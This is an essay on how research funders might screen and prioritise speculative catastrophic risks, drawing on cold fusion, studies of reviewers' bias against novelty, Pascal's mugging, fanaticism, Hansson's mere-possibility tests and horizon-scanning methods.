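Messinger and colleagues are not neutral. Two of the three belong to an MIT team in the ARPA-E programme and received support from the Anthropocene Institute, whose president has invested in a cold fusion company. They say they have no relevant financial interests, and they call their history "partial" in both senses. They think the early critics very probably dismissed some interesting new science. The 2004 reviewers, whom the department chose, deserve more weight than people who have staked their careers on the answer.

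Price's own predictions have done badly. In 2015 he was hopeful about Andrea Rossi, an Italian inventor who said he had built a powerful cold fusion reactor, and about the company Brillouin Energy. He bet several critics, at long odds, that within three years Rossi or Brillouin would have evidence good enough to make the claim more likely than not. By 2019 he had given up on Rossi, whose American backer had refused to pay him after a year-long test, but he still thought Brillouin had probably succeeded. The three physicists who judged the bets disagreed, and he lost.

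In 2022 Price gave a probability of at least 80% to the claim by Clean Planet, a Japanese company, that its devices produced large amounts of heat. He reasoned from a chart of the company's progress that either the claim was true, the company had made a gross error, or someone was being dishonest, and he thought the last two were unlikely. But companies often publish optimistic charts, and error had looked unlikely to him in Brillouin's case too. Clean Planet and Miura, a boiler manufacturer, had planned a prototype for 2022 and a commercial product for 2023. In January 2026 Price and his co-authors still described a working prototype reactor as something Clean Planet or another group might release one day. They thought the company was doing well, and it had won a grant of 1 billion yen (about $6.8 million) from the Tokyo government the year before.

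These mistakes don't refute his argument for a low bar. The judges of his bets were more open than some of his opponents to the idea that cold fusion deserved attention. But the mistakes do suggest a danger in following a neglected subject for years. Someone may begin by saying that a claim is worth a look because so much is at stake, and end up thinking that it is probably true. Funders who set a low bar for what to study should ask someone other than the subject's champions to judge the results.

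### From missed benefits to missed dangers

If scientists were wrong to dismiss cold fusion, they can still discover it later. A late warning of catastrophe may be worthless, as CSER's founders pointed out, so in this respect the case for re-examining dismissed claims is stronger when they concern dangers.

But a false positive about an energy source is easier to correct than one about human extinction. If someone sells a cold fusion boiler that doesn't work, customers will notice that it doesn't heat their water. Nobody can test a warning of human extinction this way, so a false alarm may continue to attract money or justify restrictions for decades.

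Inventors of cold fusion devices can also bypass hostile scientists. Investors and philanthropists funded the field while most physicists ignored it, because a working reactor would be worth a fortune regardless of scientific opinion. It is much harder to make a fortune by proving that a danger exists. Someone who warns about one usually depends on universities, governments and charities, so losing a good reputation may matter more.

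Cold fusion shows that a reputation trap can last for decades, but it isn't clear how many dangers have been neglected because of one as severe. Asteroid researchers were laughed at but could still publish, and most biologists had overlooked the danger from mirror bacteria rather than ridiculed it.

### Are reviewers biased against novelty?

Studies of how scientists judge new work provide broader evidence. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Kevin Boudreau, Eva Guinan and colleagues asked 142 researchers at a leading medical school to each score 15 short research proposals, randomly assigned from a set of 150. They measured a proposal's novelty by how many pairs of its subject keywords had not appeared together in earlier publications. Reviewers gave highly novel proposals lower scores. They also gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise,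 perhaps because they could see more problems.

Random assignment makes it unlikely that the novel proposals went to harsher reviewers. But the low scores may be justified, since highly novel proposals may be more likely to fail. The experiment could not show which of the low-scoring ideas would have worked.

In *Bias against novelty in science* (2017), Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan examined hundreds of thousands of papers published in 2001. They counted a paper as novel if it cited a pair of journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and about one in nine did. The most novel papers tended to appear in less prestigious journals. They were less likely than other papers to be among the most cited in the first few years, but more likely over a longer period. They were also more likely to attract very little attention. A funder that judged researchers by their recent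 citations would therefore undervalue some of the best novel work. Citations measure influence, though, and an influential paper can be wrong. The sample also leaves out ideas too strange for journals to publish.

Newer studies have mixed results. In *Is novel research worth doing?*, Misha Teplitskiy and colleagues (2022) examined more than 27,000 manuscripts submitted to 49 biology and physics journals. Manuscripts in the most novel fifth were 6.5 percentage points more likely to be accepted than those in the least novel fifth. Manuscripts that also drew on conventional combinations of sources were accepted even more often, so these journals seem to have favored new ideas that built on familiar work.

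Research funders may be more cautious. Veugelers, Wang and Stephan (2022) found that applicants to the European Research Council with a history of highly novel work were less likely to win a grant, particularly early in their careers. In *Conservatism Gets Funded?* (2022), Jacqueline Lane and colleagues let reviewers at several universities see other reviewers' scores and then change their own. Reviewers who saw lower scores reduced their own by more than those who saw higher scores raised theirs. A committee that shares its scores may therefore drop an unusual proposal because of one strong critic.

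It makes sense that journals would be more open to novelty than funders are, because a journal can judge finished results while a funder has to judge a plan. This matters for a wide net because researchers usually need money before they have results. But these studies didn't test warnings of danger. A paper with an unusual pair of keywords can combine two fields for the first time without sounding far-fetched, so it is very different from a claim that civilisation might end.

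### Hot and cold searches

In *Existential Risk, Creativity & Well-Adapted Science*, Currie argues that research on extreme risks needs more creativity than scientific careers reward. Currie, a philosopher then based at CSER, presented the paper at the 2017 workshop. He distinguishes cold searches, in which researchers work methodically through ideas close to what they already believe, from hot searches, in which they jump to distant ones. The terms come from molecules, which move faster when hot.

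Currie calls a scientific community creative if it is likely to explore a wide range of solutions. Its members don't need to be bold, because a hundred cautious researchers who start from different assumptions may explore more solutions than a hundred adventurous ones who share the same hunch.

He illustrates this with models in which scientists choose between two options without knowing which is better. Suppose the better of two treatments happens to do badly in its first few trials. If every researcher hears about those trials immediately, they may all switch to the worse treatment, and nobody will collect the data that would reveal the mistake. In some models a community does better when researchers can't see all of each other's results. Scientists could have abandoned cold fusion too early in a similar way in 1989, when reports of failed experiments spread by fax and email within weeks.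 But the models only describe how good ideas can be lost, and can't establish whether cold fusion was one.

Currie thinks modern science favours cold searches because scientists need their colleagues' approval to get grants, publications and jobs. He cites an estimate that only three or four in a hundred British PhD students will get a permanent university post. A young researcher with those odds has good reason to choose a safe subject. The head of a large laboratory may also avoid risky projects to protect the jobs of the people who work there.

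Currie argues that this matters because cold searches aren't the best way to find extreme risks. He says these risks are unprecedented, involve systems that are hard to isolate and study, and may come from sources nobody has considered. He compares the subject to palaeontology, where researchers with little evidence have made progress by speculating freely and borrowing methods from many fields. He proposes that a science should be "well-adapted", with incentives that suit the problem it faces. He admits that his list of causes of conservatism is speculative, and he leaves it to others to work out which of them funders should change.

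Schneider (2020), in *Creativity in the social epistemology of science*, questions whether Currie's account applies as widely as it is meant to. He draws on remarks by the physicist Carlo Rovelli, who complained in 2018 that many theoretical physicists were too willing to guess at new theories. Rovelli thought the great advances in physics had usually come from new data or from taking successful older theories very seriously. If Rovelli is right, a field can make many long jumps and still be in poor health. Schneider concludes that we don't yet understand how creativity and conservatism affect the progress of science.

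This objection is a good reason not to reward strangeness for its own sake. Currie concedes that his definition does not clearly separate a creative search from a chaotic one. But hot and cold searches may suit different stages of the work. A hot search can help researchers think of a danger such as mirror bacteria. Physicists used a cold search to rule out the ignition of the atmosphere, working step by step through well-tested physics. A wide net needs people who are good at each kind of search, and they will often be different people.

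### Would Price's remedies help?

The first of Price's four recommendations is to popularise Douglas's point about the consequences of error with a slogan such as "big bang, low bar". The slogan would do little harm, but it might not have changed the argument over cold fusion, because Price's critics already accepted the principle and disputed only the probability.

Price also wants scientists to understand reputation traps, so that they can ask whether they are rejecting a claim because of its evidence or its image. That is a sensible question to ask oneself but a poor argument to use against someone else. In his 2015 essay, Price told readers that if they thought him flaky without having studied the evidence, their reaction was a symptom of the trap, but anyone with a bad idea could say the same. It would be more useful to ask a sceptic what result would change their mind, and whether anyone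 could get that result cheaply.

Price's third proposal is to discourage insults such as "crank", "crackpot" and "pseudoscience", which he calls epistemic slurs. They attack the person as well as the claim, and people who know nothing about the subject can easily repeat them. Scientists can reject a claim without calling anyone a crank. But Price's list also includes "debunk", and the public sometimes needs a short, clear word for a claim that has failed every good test, such as the idea that the MMR vaccine causes autism. Politeness also doesn't ensure that unusual research gets funded, since a funder can politely turn down every unusual proposal.

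The last recommendation is epistemic humility, including attention to people closer to the evidence. But the people closest to a fringe subject are usually those who already believe in it, because the others have left. The 18 reviewers in 2004 are a better guide, because they had studied the evidence without having chosen the field. Mavericks should be humble too, and those who ask critics to admit that they might be wrong should be equally careful about giving a company's claims an 80% probability.

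Google's programme did more for cold fusion than any of the four. Google, a respected organisation, paid good scientists to look for the effect, kept the work quiet until they had finished, and let them publish a negative result. Other institutions could then support research without seeming foolish. This resembles the CSER founders' original plan to lend their reputations to neglected risks, and it doesn't require a whole profession to change how it behaves. In 2015 Price also suggested a prize for the first reliable repetition of the 1989 experiment. A prize costs the sponsor little if the effect doesn't exist, but it would be harder to design one for a danger that nobody should try to demonstrate.

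### The mavericks who were right

Price often mentions Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, the Australian doctors who discovered that bacteria cause most stomach ulcers. Most doctors at the time blamed ulcers on stress and acid, and thought bacteria couldn't live in the stomach. In 1984 Marshall drank a culture of the bacteria and developed an inflamed stomach. Ten years later an American expert panel recommended antibiotics for infected ulcer patients, and the two men won a Nobel prize in 2005. Price argues that patients would have had better treatment if people had listened to Marshall and Warren earlier.

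For every Marshall and Warren, there are many mavericks who were wrong, as Price and his colleagues admitted when they applied for CSER's funding. Being laughed at is therefore very weak evidence that someone is right. A funder who backed every ridiculed doctor in the hope of finding another Marshall would mostly pay for useless treatments.

But Marshall and Warren made a claim that others could check. Other doctors could look for the bacteria in samples from their own patients, and many soon found them. It took longer to show that the bacteria caused the ulcers, and that killing them stopped the ulcers from coming back, because this required clinical trials. Some of the ten-year delay was therefore spent on careful research. Supporters of a wide net can accept that most mavericks are wrong and still ask funders to pay for a cheap test when one is available.

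## Does the argument require taking every scenario seriously?

The case for a wide net doesn't require taking every scenario seriously, provided that funders cap the losses they count and reject scenarios that nobody could investigate. Without those limits, the argument is easy to abuse, because the threshold for studying a scenario falls as the possible loss grows, and anyone can imagine a bigger loss.

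A single ordinary study of the invented catastrophe is worth funding when the probability is above about 1 in 450. Suppose someone insists that the danger is a million times worse, so that a correct warning would save a million times as much. The threshold drops to about 1 in 450 million, although nobody has produced any new evidence. A funder who followed the formula would fund the most extravagant stories first, because an imagined loss can always be made larger than the loss from any real danger.

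### Pascal's mugging

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, named this problem in a 2007 blog post about a mugger who threatens to kill an astronomical number of people. Bostrom (2009) turned it into a dialogue in *Pascal's mugging*. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back ten times its value the next day. Pascal puts the chance that he will keep his word at 1 in 1,000. The mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times the value, but Pascal says he finds that promise much harder to believe, since the man probably doesn't have that much money.

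The mugger then says he has magic powers. He asks how likely it is that he has them and will use them to keep any promise he makes, however generous. Pascal says 1 in 10 quadrillion, or 1 in 10^16, and this answer costs him his wallet. The money in it is worth one happy day to him, and the mugger offers an extra 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Pascal's expected gain in days is

10^18 ÷ 10^16 − 1 = 99.

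He values every extra day as much as the last and doesn't mind risk, so he hands over the wallet. Unlike Pascal's wager, the offer involves no infinite rewards, so rejecting infinities wouldn't give him a reason to refuse.

Pascal's mistake may have been to give the same probability for every promise. If his probability of receiving N days were always less than 1 in N, no promise would be worth the wallet. But that rule is hard to justify in general. Someone who applied it to asteroids would start from odds of eight billion to one against any astronomer's claim that a single rocket could save everyone on Earth.

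The mugger doesn't need to claim magical powers either. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks for a pint, arguing that everyday actions have some minute chance of affecting humanity's long-term future. Researchers have seriously used similar arithmetic. Bostrom suggested in 2013 that reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percent might be worth a hundred times as much as saving a million lives, because so many people could live in the next billion years.

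Defenders of work on such risks say that it isn't a case of Pascal's mugging. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* compares such work to voting, which most people consider reasonable even though one vote hardly ever decides an election. That is a fair reply for dangers with a probability of, say, 1 in a million, but it doesn't show how improbable a danger must be before we can ignore it.

### Tiny chances of vast gains

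Philosophers use "fanaticism" for the view that a tiny chance of a large enough good is better than any modest good that is certain. In an example from Harris's *Summary* of a paper on the subject, someone has £1,500 to donate. One charity would spend it on mosquito nets and probably save a life. Another wants to simulate brains on computers so that valuable life could continue indefinitely, which is probably physically impossible. If the simulation project has the higher expected value, a fanatic will give it the money.

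Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism* (2022), accepts fanaticism because he thinks the alternatives are worse. People who reject it must at some point turn down trades that look clearly attractive. They must also either rank pairs of gambles with the same structure inconsistently or let a minute difference in probability change their ranking. Their choices may even depend on what happened in ancient Egypt. For example, if extra happy lives count for less the more there have already been, the value of saving people today depends partly on how many Egyptians were happy. They may also prefer one option while knowing that they would prefer the other if they learned more.

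Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has an unattractive feature. Suppose a dying woman has a ticket for one more year of happy life. Someone offers to swap it for a ticket for ten years that is 99.9% as likely to win, then keeps offering swaps on the same terms. Each swap looks worth taking. But after 50,000 of them, the prize is enormous and her chance of getting it is about 1 in 5 billion trillion, so she will almost certainly die at once.

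The theory is reckless if it implies that she should make every swap, and timid if it implies that she should stop somewhere, because stopping means giving up a vastly larger prize to avoid a very small extra risk. The only other alternative is to say that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first. This means rejecting the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

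Ignoring probabilities below some cutoff is a timid policy. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* defends it by also ignoring the change in probability at each swap, on the grounds that the change is too small to count. But 50,000 such changes can add up to one that is large enough to count. Similarly, a funder who ignores any danger with a probability below 1 in a million will ignore 1,000 separate dangers at 1 in 10 million each, although the chance that at least one of them is real is about 1 in 10,000.

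The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel responded to Beckstead and Thomas by denying that anyone has to solve the paradox. His blog post *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024) describes decision theory as a tool that fails when values are huge and that people can choose not to use. Most people would probably deal with the mugger this way, but a funder still has to know when to stop using decision theory.

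### Why cheap studies don't depend on the paradox

Fortunately, the case for studying dangers at 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000 works with ordinary stakes. Suppose a danger has a 1-in-100,000 chance of being real. If it is real, it will kill all 8 billion people now alive, but a $50 billion response would halve the chance of that. As before, the government responds only if two independent studies confirm the danger, which they do a quarter of the time when it is real. The expected number of lives saved is

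8 billion × 1/100,000 × 1/4 × 1/2 = 10,000.

The average cost is about $7 million, or roughly $700 per life saved. It comes mostly from the first study ($2 million) and the small chance of responding to a danger that doesn't exist ($5 million). If a real danger had only a one-in-ten chance of striking, the cost per life saved would be about $7,000, still far less than rich countries pay to save a life by making roads safer.

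This calculation leaves out future generations, so at most 8 billion lives are at stake, and imagining a larger catastrophe can't lower the threshold any further. At a probability of 1 in 10 billion, the same two-stage check would cost about $70 million per life, and a funder could reasonably refuse to pay for it. Someone who also counts future generations will want to study less probable dangers and may then face Wilkinson's dilemma, but they can still agree with everyone else about dangers with a probability of 1 in 100,000.

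A person who ignores small probabilities would need a very high cutoff to object to the argument. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon proposed a cutoff of 1 in 10,000, roughly a healthy 56-year-old man's chance of dying within a day. But if airlines ignored crash risks below 1 in 10,000 per flight, the world's 100,000 daily flights could produce ten crashes a day.

A harder problem is telling a danger with a probability of 1 in 100,000 from one with a probability of 1 in 10 billion. Researchers have no observed frequencies for most far-fetched scenarios, so funders need a way to sort them that doesn't start with a probability estimate.

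### Mere possibilities

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, defines a mere possibility argument as one that draws a conclusion solely from the possibility that an action will have some consequence. For example, someone might argue that people should not develop nanotechnology because it could lead to mind control.

Pointing out that something might be dangerous can be a good argument against it. If a visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly made pistol and playfully holds it to his head, it is enough to tell him that it might be loaded, because he loses nothing by putting it down. The same kind of argument is much less convincing against research on tiny devices that carry drugs to the right organ. The devices might turn out to be toxic after many years of use, but they might also cure people whom existing treatments can't.

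People can invent as many mere possibility arguments as they like, since almost any action could conceivably start a chain of events that ends in war. Hansson therefore proposes two tests. The test of alternative effects is to look for an opposite consequence of the same action that is at least as plausible and at least as important. The test of alternative causes is to ask whether the bad outcome, or an equally bad one, is just as plausible without the action. An argument that fails either test gives no reason to avoid the action. Hansson applies the second test to the worry that nanotechnology will widen the gap between rich and poor. Any useful new technology could do that, including any funded in place of nanotechnology.

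Suppose someone warns that a new kind of computer network could change politics in some unforeseen way and cause a world war. The network could just as well help governments understand each other and prevent one, so the warning fails the test of alternative effects. A world war could also start without the network, so the warning fails the test of alternative causes too.

Suppose a company wants to release an engineered bacterium into the sea to digest plastic waste. A critic warns that it could pass the gene for its plastic-digesting enzyme to ordinary bacteria. These might then spread on land and destroy the insulation on electric cables, causing power grids to fail around the world. The release might clean up the sea, but that matters far less than keeping the world's electricity running. Bacteria could evolve a similar enzyme on their own, but probably more slowly, because the company's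 engineers have deliberately made theirs work faster. The warning passes both tests because the critic has named a mechanism specific to this release. This is a good reason to study the bacterium, but not yet a good reason to ban it.

The mugger is a harder case. Pascal could imagine a rival magician who will reward him for keeping his wallet, and if both magicians are equally likely, the offers cancel out. But the mugger has made his promise out loud, which may make him very slightly more believable. With the numbers in the dialogue, Pascal should hand over his wallet if the rival is more than 1% less likely than the mugger. The tests work only if people ignore differences in plausibility that are too small to judge.

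Hansson designed his tests for arguments about what to do, and they are too strict for deciding what to study. He discusses insect-sized flying robots, which armies could use for attacks but also for gathering intelligence that might make war less likely. If both effects are equally plausible, there is no reason yet to ban or promote the robots, but there may be a strong reason to find out which effect is more likely. The vague warning about a computer network isn't worth studying, because no study could settle it.

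Dismissing a scenario doesn't require proof that it is impossible. Hansson, in *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?* (2020), recalls a 1969 scare about "polywater", a supposed form of water that would turn all natural water on Earth into more of itself. Some people proposed precautions, but the claim was chemically very implausible, and scientists soon showed that the substance didn't exist. Hansson also dismisses the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism. It is possible only in the sense that skipping ropes might cause autism or the vaccine might prevent it, since studies found no link and nobody has suggested a plausible mechanism.

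He worries that speculation takes attention away from real problems. Philosophers who write about brain implants have discussed mind control at length, when they could have been helping doctors think about changes in patients' personalities. Fears can also outlast the uncertainty that caused them. Biologists paused some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 because they weren't sure the experiments were safe, and resumed them with safeguards after a conference in February 1975. More than 40 years later, activists were still describing genetic modification as largely unknown and potentially disastrous.

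### Made-up numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their AI as Normal Technology essay that policy should not be based on estimates of extinction risk from AI. They see three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. A forecaster can use the frequency of similar events, as car insurers do, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened. A forecaster can also calculate the probability from a trusted theory, which works fairly well for asteroids, but no such theory covers technological progress and governance. The third way is personal judgement, which they describe as feelings dressed up as numbers.

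These judgements vary widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a months-long tournament in which participants tried to persuade each other, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and a quarter of the experts put it at 12% or more. The median among forecasters with a strong general record was 0.38%, and a quarter of them gave a figure close to zero.

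The wording of the question can make an even bigger difference. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal describes a survey of 912 American college graduates. When researchers asked for a percentage, the median estimate for human extinction by 2100 was 5%. In a follow-up, they first gave examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

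Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a good track record would help. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. If the probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take about 100 million forecasts to be fairly sure that the more accurate forecaster would get the better score under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate every remote danger and still have an excellent track record.

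Testing forecasts on many rare events would expose this much sooner. If a forecaster gives a 1% probability to each of 300 unrelated events and none happens, the forecasts are probably too high, because correct ones would produce that result only about 5% of the time. But nobody has a list of 300 comparable events that could have caused human extinction. The lack of similar events is therefore the stronger objection, and it applies to most of the dangers a wide net would catch.

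Risk estimates can also be too low. Hansson (2016), in *Evaluating the Uncertainties*, notes that an influential 1975 report predicted nuclear reactor core damage once in every 20,000 years of operation. Reactors have since run for about 15,000 years in total and have had ten such accidents, or one every 1,500 years. The analysts underestimated the risk by a factor of about 13, even though they were studying machines that already existed.

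A funder who declines to estimate a probability still has to make a decision. Refusing to pay for a $2 million study because the probability is unknowable has the same effect as refusing because it seems too low. titotal, who considers estimates of extinction risk more confusing than helpful, quotes the defence that a decision based on a made-up number may be better than a made-up decision. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to adopt policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and one of their readers asked whether those policies shouldn't also help if the risk is high.

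Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof isn't equal, because a government that limits people's freedom owes them a better reason than a forecaster's hunch, which they can't examine. This argument is persuasive when applied to restrictions on AI development, but it has much less force against a study, which costs little and restricts nobody.

### Why the most worrying dangers are often the least understood

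In *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks*, Ben Garfinkel points out that people who study existential risk tend to worry most about the dangers that are hardest to analyse. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord ranks unforeseen technological dangers above nuclear war and climate change. He also says the case for existential risk from AI is more speculative than the case for any other major risk he discusses.

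Garfinkel thinks reasonable people would end up worrying most about dangers that are hard to analyse. Suppose researchers hear of ten alarming dangers, five easy to analyse and five hard, and give each a 10% chance of being a major risk. There is a 59% chance that all five easy ones turn out to be harmless, in which case the researchers stop worrying about them. They still give each hard one a 10% chance, because they haven't learned anything about it. The dangers at the top of their list are now all hard to analyse, although at the start they had no more reason to fear these than the easy ones.

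He argues that researchers should worry more about a danger they can't clear up, even if they will probably look too worried in hindsight. He compares such dangers to slot machines that either always pay or never do. Suppose there are two machines, each with a 10% chance of being the kind that pays. If a call to the manufacturer shows that one never pays, and nobody can learn anything about the other, it makes sense to bet on the other.

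One reader objected to the 10% figure. When something first made him think "maybe that could be a huge threat", he would expect to decide later, about 99% of the time, that it wasn't. Even if he gave each of those cases a 1% risk and treated the rest as certain doom, the average would be only about 2%. Garfinkel replied that the 10% applied only to the most plausible dangers, and that he would start below 1% for something like the collapse of honeybee populations. The reader's figure, or something far lower, is a better starting point for a wide net, because most of the scenarios it covers will be much less plausible than nuclear war.

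Random error adds to the problem. Suppose 20 scenarios all have a true probability of 1 in 1,000, and an expert's estimate for each is equally likely to be right, ten times too low or ten times too high. The chance that at least one scenario is estimated at 1 in 100 is 1 − (2/3)^20, or more than 99.9%. That scenario will top the list even though it is no more likely than the others. The highest of many noisy estimates tends to have a large upward error, which decision analysts call the optimiser's curse.

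The curse remains even if some scenarios really are more probable than others. Suppose one of the 20 has a true probability of 1 in 100. Any scenario that the expert rates at 1 in 100 is still 19 times more likely to be one of the other 19 than that one.

A wider net makes this worse, because more scenarios mean more chances for an extreme error. Researchers can correct for it by moving high estimates towards the base rate, and further when the evidence is weaker. They can also ask a second team to estimate the top few scenarios without seeing the first figures. The new estimates will contain errors too, but those errors won't have affected which scenarios were picked.

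Researchers can still have good reason to study the scenarios with the highest and least certain estimates. Another reader compared the choice to a gambler's choice among unfamiliar slot machines. One successful strategy is to play the machine that could plausibly pay the most, although it will often disappoint. The reader added that a gambler who understood this wouldn't expect such machines to pay as well as they seem to. Similarly, an uncertain danger can be the best one to study next even if it isn't the one to fear most.

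### What a scenario needs

Because the probability estimates are so weak, the first sorting of scenarios should depend on four useful questions that people can answer without them: Has someone named a mechanism? Is it consistent with known facts? Could a test show whether it works? Could anyone do something about the danger if it were real?

| Scenario | Mechanism | Consistent with known facts | Possible test | Possible response |
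|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal's mugger | Magic | No | Ask for some magic first | Hand over the wallet |
| A computer network causes a world war | None stated | Yes | None | None in particular |
| Polywater | Turns ordinary water into itself | Very doubtful | Laboratory analysis | Stop making it |
| Plastic-eating bacterium | Gene spreads to bacteria on land | Yes | Grow it with other bacteria and cable insulation | Keep it in closed tanks |

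Only the bacterium clearly passes. Polywater is borderline, and a quick laboratory check was a sensible way to settle it. The mugger fails because his powers contradict everything Pascal knows about the world, whatever probability Pascal assigns to them. Tellingly, Pascal also never asks him to demonstrate them.

Being consistent with known facts is a lower standard than being supported by them. Szilard had no experimental support for his chain reaction in 1934, but nothing physicists knew ruled it out. With his proposed test and secret patent, he would have met all four criteria. Catastrophic AI is a more mixed case, because developers can already test some of the steps, such as whether a system will evade its controls, but not yet others.

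Some dangers are plausible physics but should be excluded because nobody could respond to them. For example, empty space might one day change into a different state on its own, and the change would spread at almost the speed of light and destroy the Earth without warning. Physicists may want to study this for its own sake, but a funder who wants to prevent disasters has no reason to pay for it.

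## How should research effort be divided among uncertain dangers?

Funders should spend a little checking each of many scenarios and a lot on the few that pass. They should also set aside some money for preparations that would help in almost any disaster. How many real dangers they catch will depend on who suggests the scenarios and how often the early checks reject a real danger.

### Spending in stages

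Suppose a funder has collected 200 scenarios. It pays $20,000 for a first look at each, enough for a researcher to spend a few weeks checking whether the mechanism makes sense. The best 20 get a $500,000 study, and the two most worrying of those get a $10 million research programme. The total is $34 million. Giving all 200 the $500,000 study would cost $100 million by itself, and most of that would be spent on scenarios that a competent researcher could have set aside within a month.

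The drawback is that a real danger has to get through every stage. Suppose it has a 70% chance of surviving the first look, an 80% chance of surviving the study and a 90% chance of being recognised in the final programme. Its chance of passing all three is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 50%, so the funder would miss about half of the real dangers on its list.

| Stage | Cost | Real dangers that get through | How a real danger can drop out |
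|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering scenarios | Small | Unknown | Nobody thinks of it, or nobody dares to suggest it |
| First look at 200 | $4 million | 70% | The researcher doesn't know the field, or a key fact is still undiscovered |
| Study of 20 | $10 million | 80% | The team tests the wrong version of the danger |
| Programme for 2 | $20 million | 90% | The evidence stays ambiguous |

Studying all 200 scenarios without a first look would raise the chance of catching a real danger to 72%, but it would cost $86 million more. A cheaper option is to pay a second researcher to look at each scenario independently, and to study any scenario that either researcher recommends. A real danger would then have a 91% chance of reaching the study stage. If the later stages work as well as before, the funder would catch about 66% of the real dangers. This would add $4 million for first looks and at most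 $10 million for studies. The funder would get most of the improvement for about a sixth of the extra money, although the gain would be smaller if the two researchers tend to miss the same dangers.

The funder also has to guard against false alarms in the final stage. A 1-in-1,500 chance that the whole exercise leads to a needless $50 billion response would cost as much, on average, as all the research. Each of the final programmes should therefore pay for a separate team to check its results.

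### Moving a scenario up, down or back

A scenario should get higher priority when it survives a test that could have ruled it out, when someone finds an easy way to check whether the danger is real, or when the time to act is running out. If a treaty takes ten years to negotiate, a danger that might arrive in twelve years is more urgent than a slightly more likely one that is fifty years away.

A danger should move down the list of priorities when someone shows that a step leading to it can't happen, or when it becomes clear that no finding would change what anybody does. Time passing without the event is a much weaker reason. In the House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023), a peer complained that the British government had rated a severe solar storm like the Carrington Event of 1859 as a one-in-100-year risk, then changed this to one in 200 years after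 more than 100 years without one. He called this an odd approach to probability.

The quiet period is weak evidence for a lower estimate. If the chance of a storm is 1 in 100 each year, there is a 22% chance of going 150 years without one, and if it is 1 in 200, there is a 47% chance. The record therefore favours the lower figure by only about two to one. Beard and colleagues describe a proposal by Gordon Woo, a catastrophe modeller, to count near misses as well as disasters. In July 2012 the Sun produced a storm of roughly Carrington size that would probably have hit the Earth if it had happened a week earlier. An analyst who counted it would be less willing to lower the estimate.

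To reconsider a rejected scenario, the funder needs to have recorded why it rejected it and what would change its mind. Someone who had turned down Szilard's chain reaction in 1934 because no suitable element was known could have reconsidered it as soon as Hahn split uranium.

The funder can also audit its rejections. For $600,000, a second team could take a first look at 30 of the 180 rejected scenarios. If this team would have promoted three of them, that suggests it would have promoted about 18 of the 180. The two teams would then agree on only about two of the 20 scenarios each chose, the same overlap expected if both had chosen at random. That result would show that the first look isn't worth its price, though not which team is right.

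### How experts gather and rank scenarios

Horizon scanning is an organised search for emerging problems. In a scan that conservation scientists have run every year since 2009, each participant suggests several issues, and everyone scores the full list privately. The organisers drop the low-scoring issues and ask participants to investigate some that others proposed. The group then meets to discuss the findings and scores the remaining issues again to choose 15. In 2017 Bonnie Wintle and colleagues, including researchers at CSER, used a similar process for biological engineering. They narrowed 70 issues to 20 they considered emerging, potentially global in impact and little known outside the field.

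These scans borrow from the Delphi technique, which the research organisation RAND developed in the 1950s. Experts answer the same questions over two or more rounds. After each round, a facilitator sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and the reasons for them. Experts with extreme answers have to justify them, and everyone can then revise their answers. Beard and colleagues warn that some participants may move towards the group just to avoid causing friction. A newer method, the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate), lets experts argue openly but keeps their final estimates private and doesn't require them to agree.

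How the organisers combine the experts' answers can decide the result. Suppose nine experts put a danger at 1 in a million and the tenth puts it at 1 in 100. The median is 1 in a million, but the average is about 1 in 1,000. If two independent studies are worthwhile above 1 in 16,000, as in the earlier example, they would be worthwhile using the average but not the median. It would be better to ask the tenth expert for reasons before choosing either. *Prioritization of hazards for risk and resilience management* criticises risk matrices, which plot likelihood against impact, for reducing a panel's views to a single point and discarding its disagreements.

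A facilitator can also get useful answers from people who at first refuse to take the question seriously. The researcher David Manheim asked infectious disease experts how likely it was that a natural disease would kill a billion people. They initially disputed that this could happen. He pointed out that other natural events could be catastrophic, asked for a fundamental reason why a disease could not, and got them to describe what such a disease would need to be like. They then reached a reasonable consensus. One still thought the outcome impossible, but now explained why, saying that public health measures would always stop the disease in time. None would let him quote them, because they thought even discussing such an event could damage their reputations. This is unusually direct evidence for the CSER founders' claim about scientific culture, although it comes from a single unpublished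 exercise.

Some panels screen a long list of risks before making careful estimates. In *A structured elicitation method to identify key direct risk factors*, a study of natural resource management, the experts first dropped, as a group, any pairing of a risk and a natural feature that they thought had a 5% chance or less of causing failure. They then assessed the rest individually and anonymously. That cutoff would remove nearly every far-fetched danger. Screening as a group also lets one confident person get an unusual idea rejected before anyone has examined it, so private scores would be safer.

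Evidence on how well horizon scans work is limited. In 2019 conservation scientists reviewed the 15 issues from their first scan. Microplastic pollution, laboratory-grown meat and the use of mobile devices to monitor the environment had all become important, while some other issues had developed little. This is encouraging, but a review of listed issues can't show how many important ones the scan missed. To measure false negatives, researchers have to start with the surprises of the past decade and check whether earlier scans had mentioned them.

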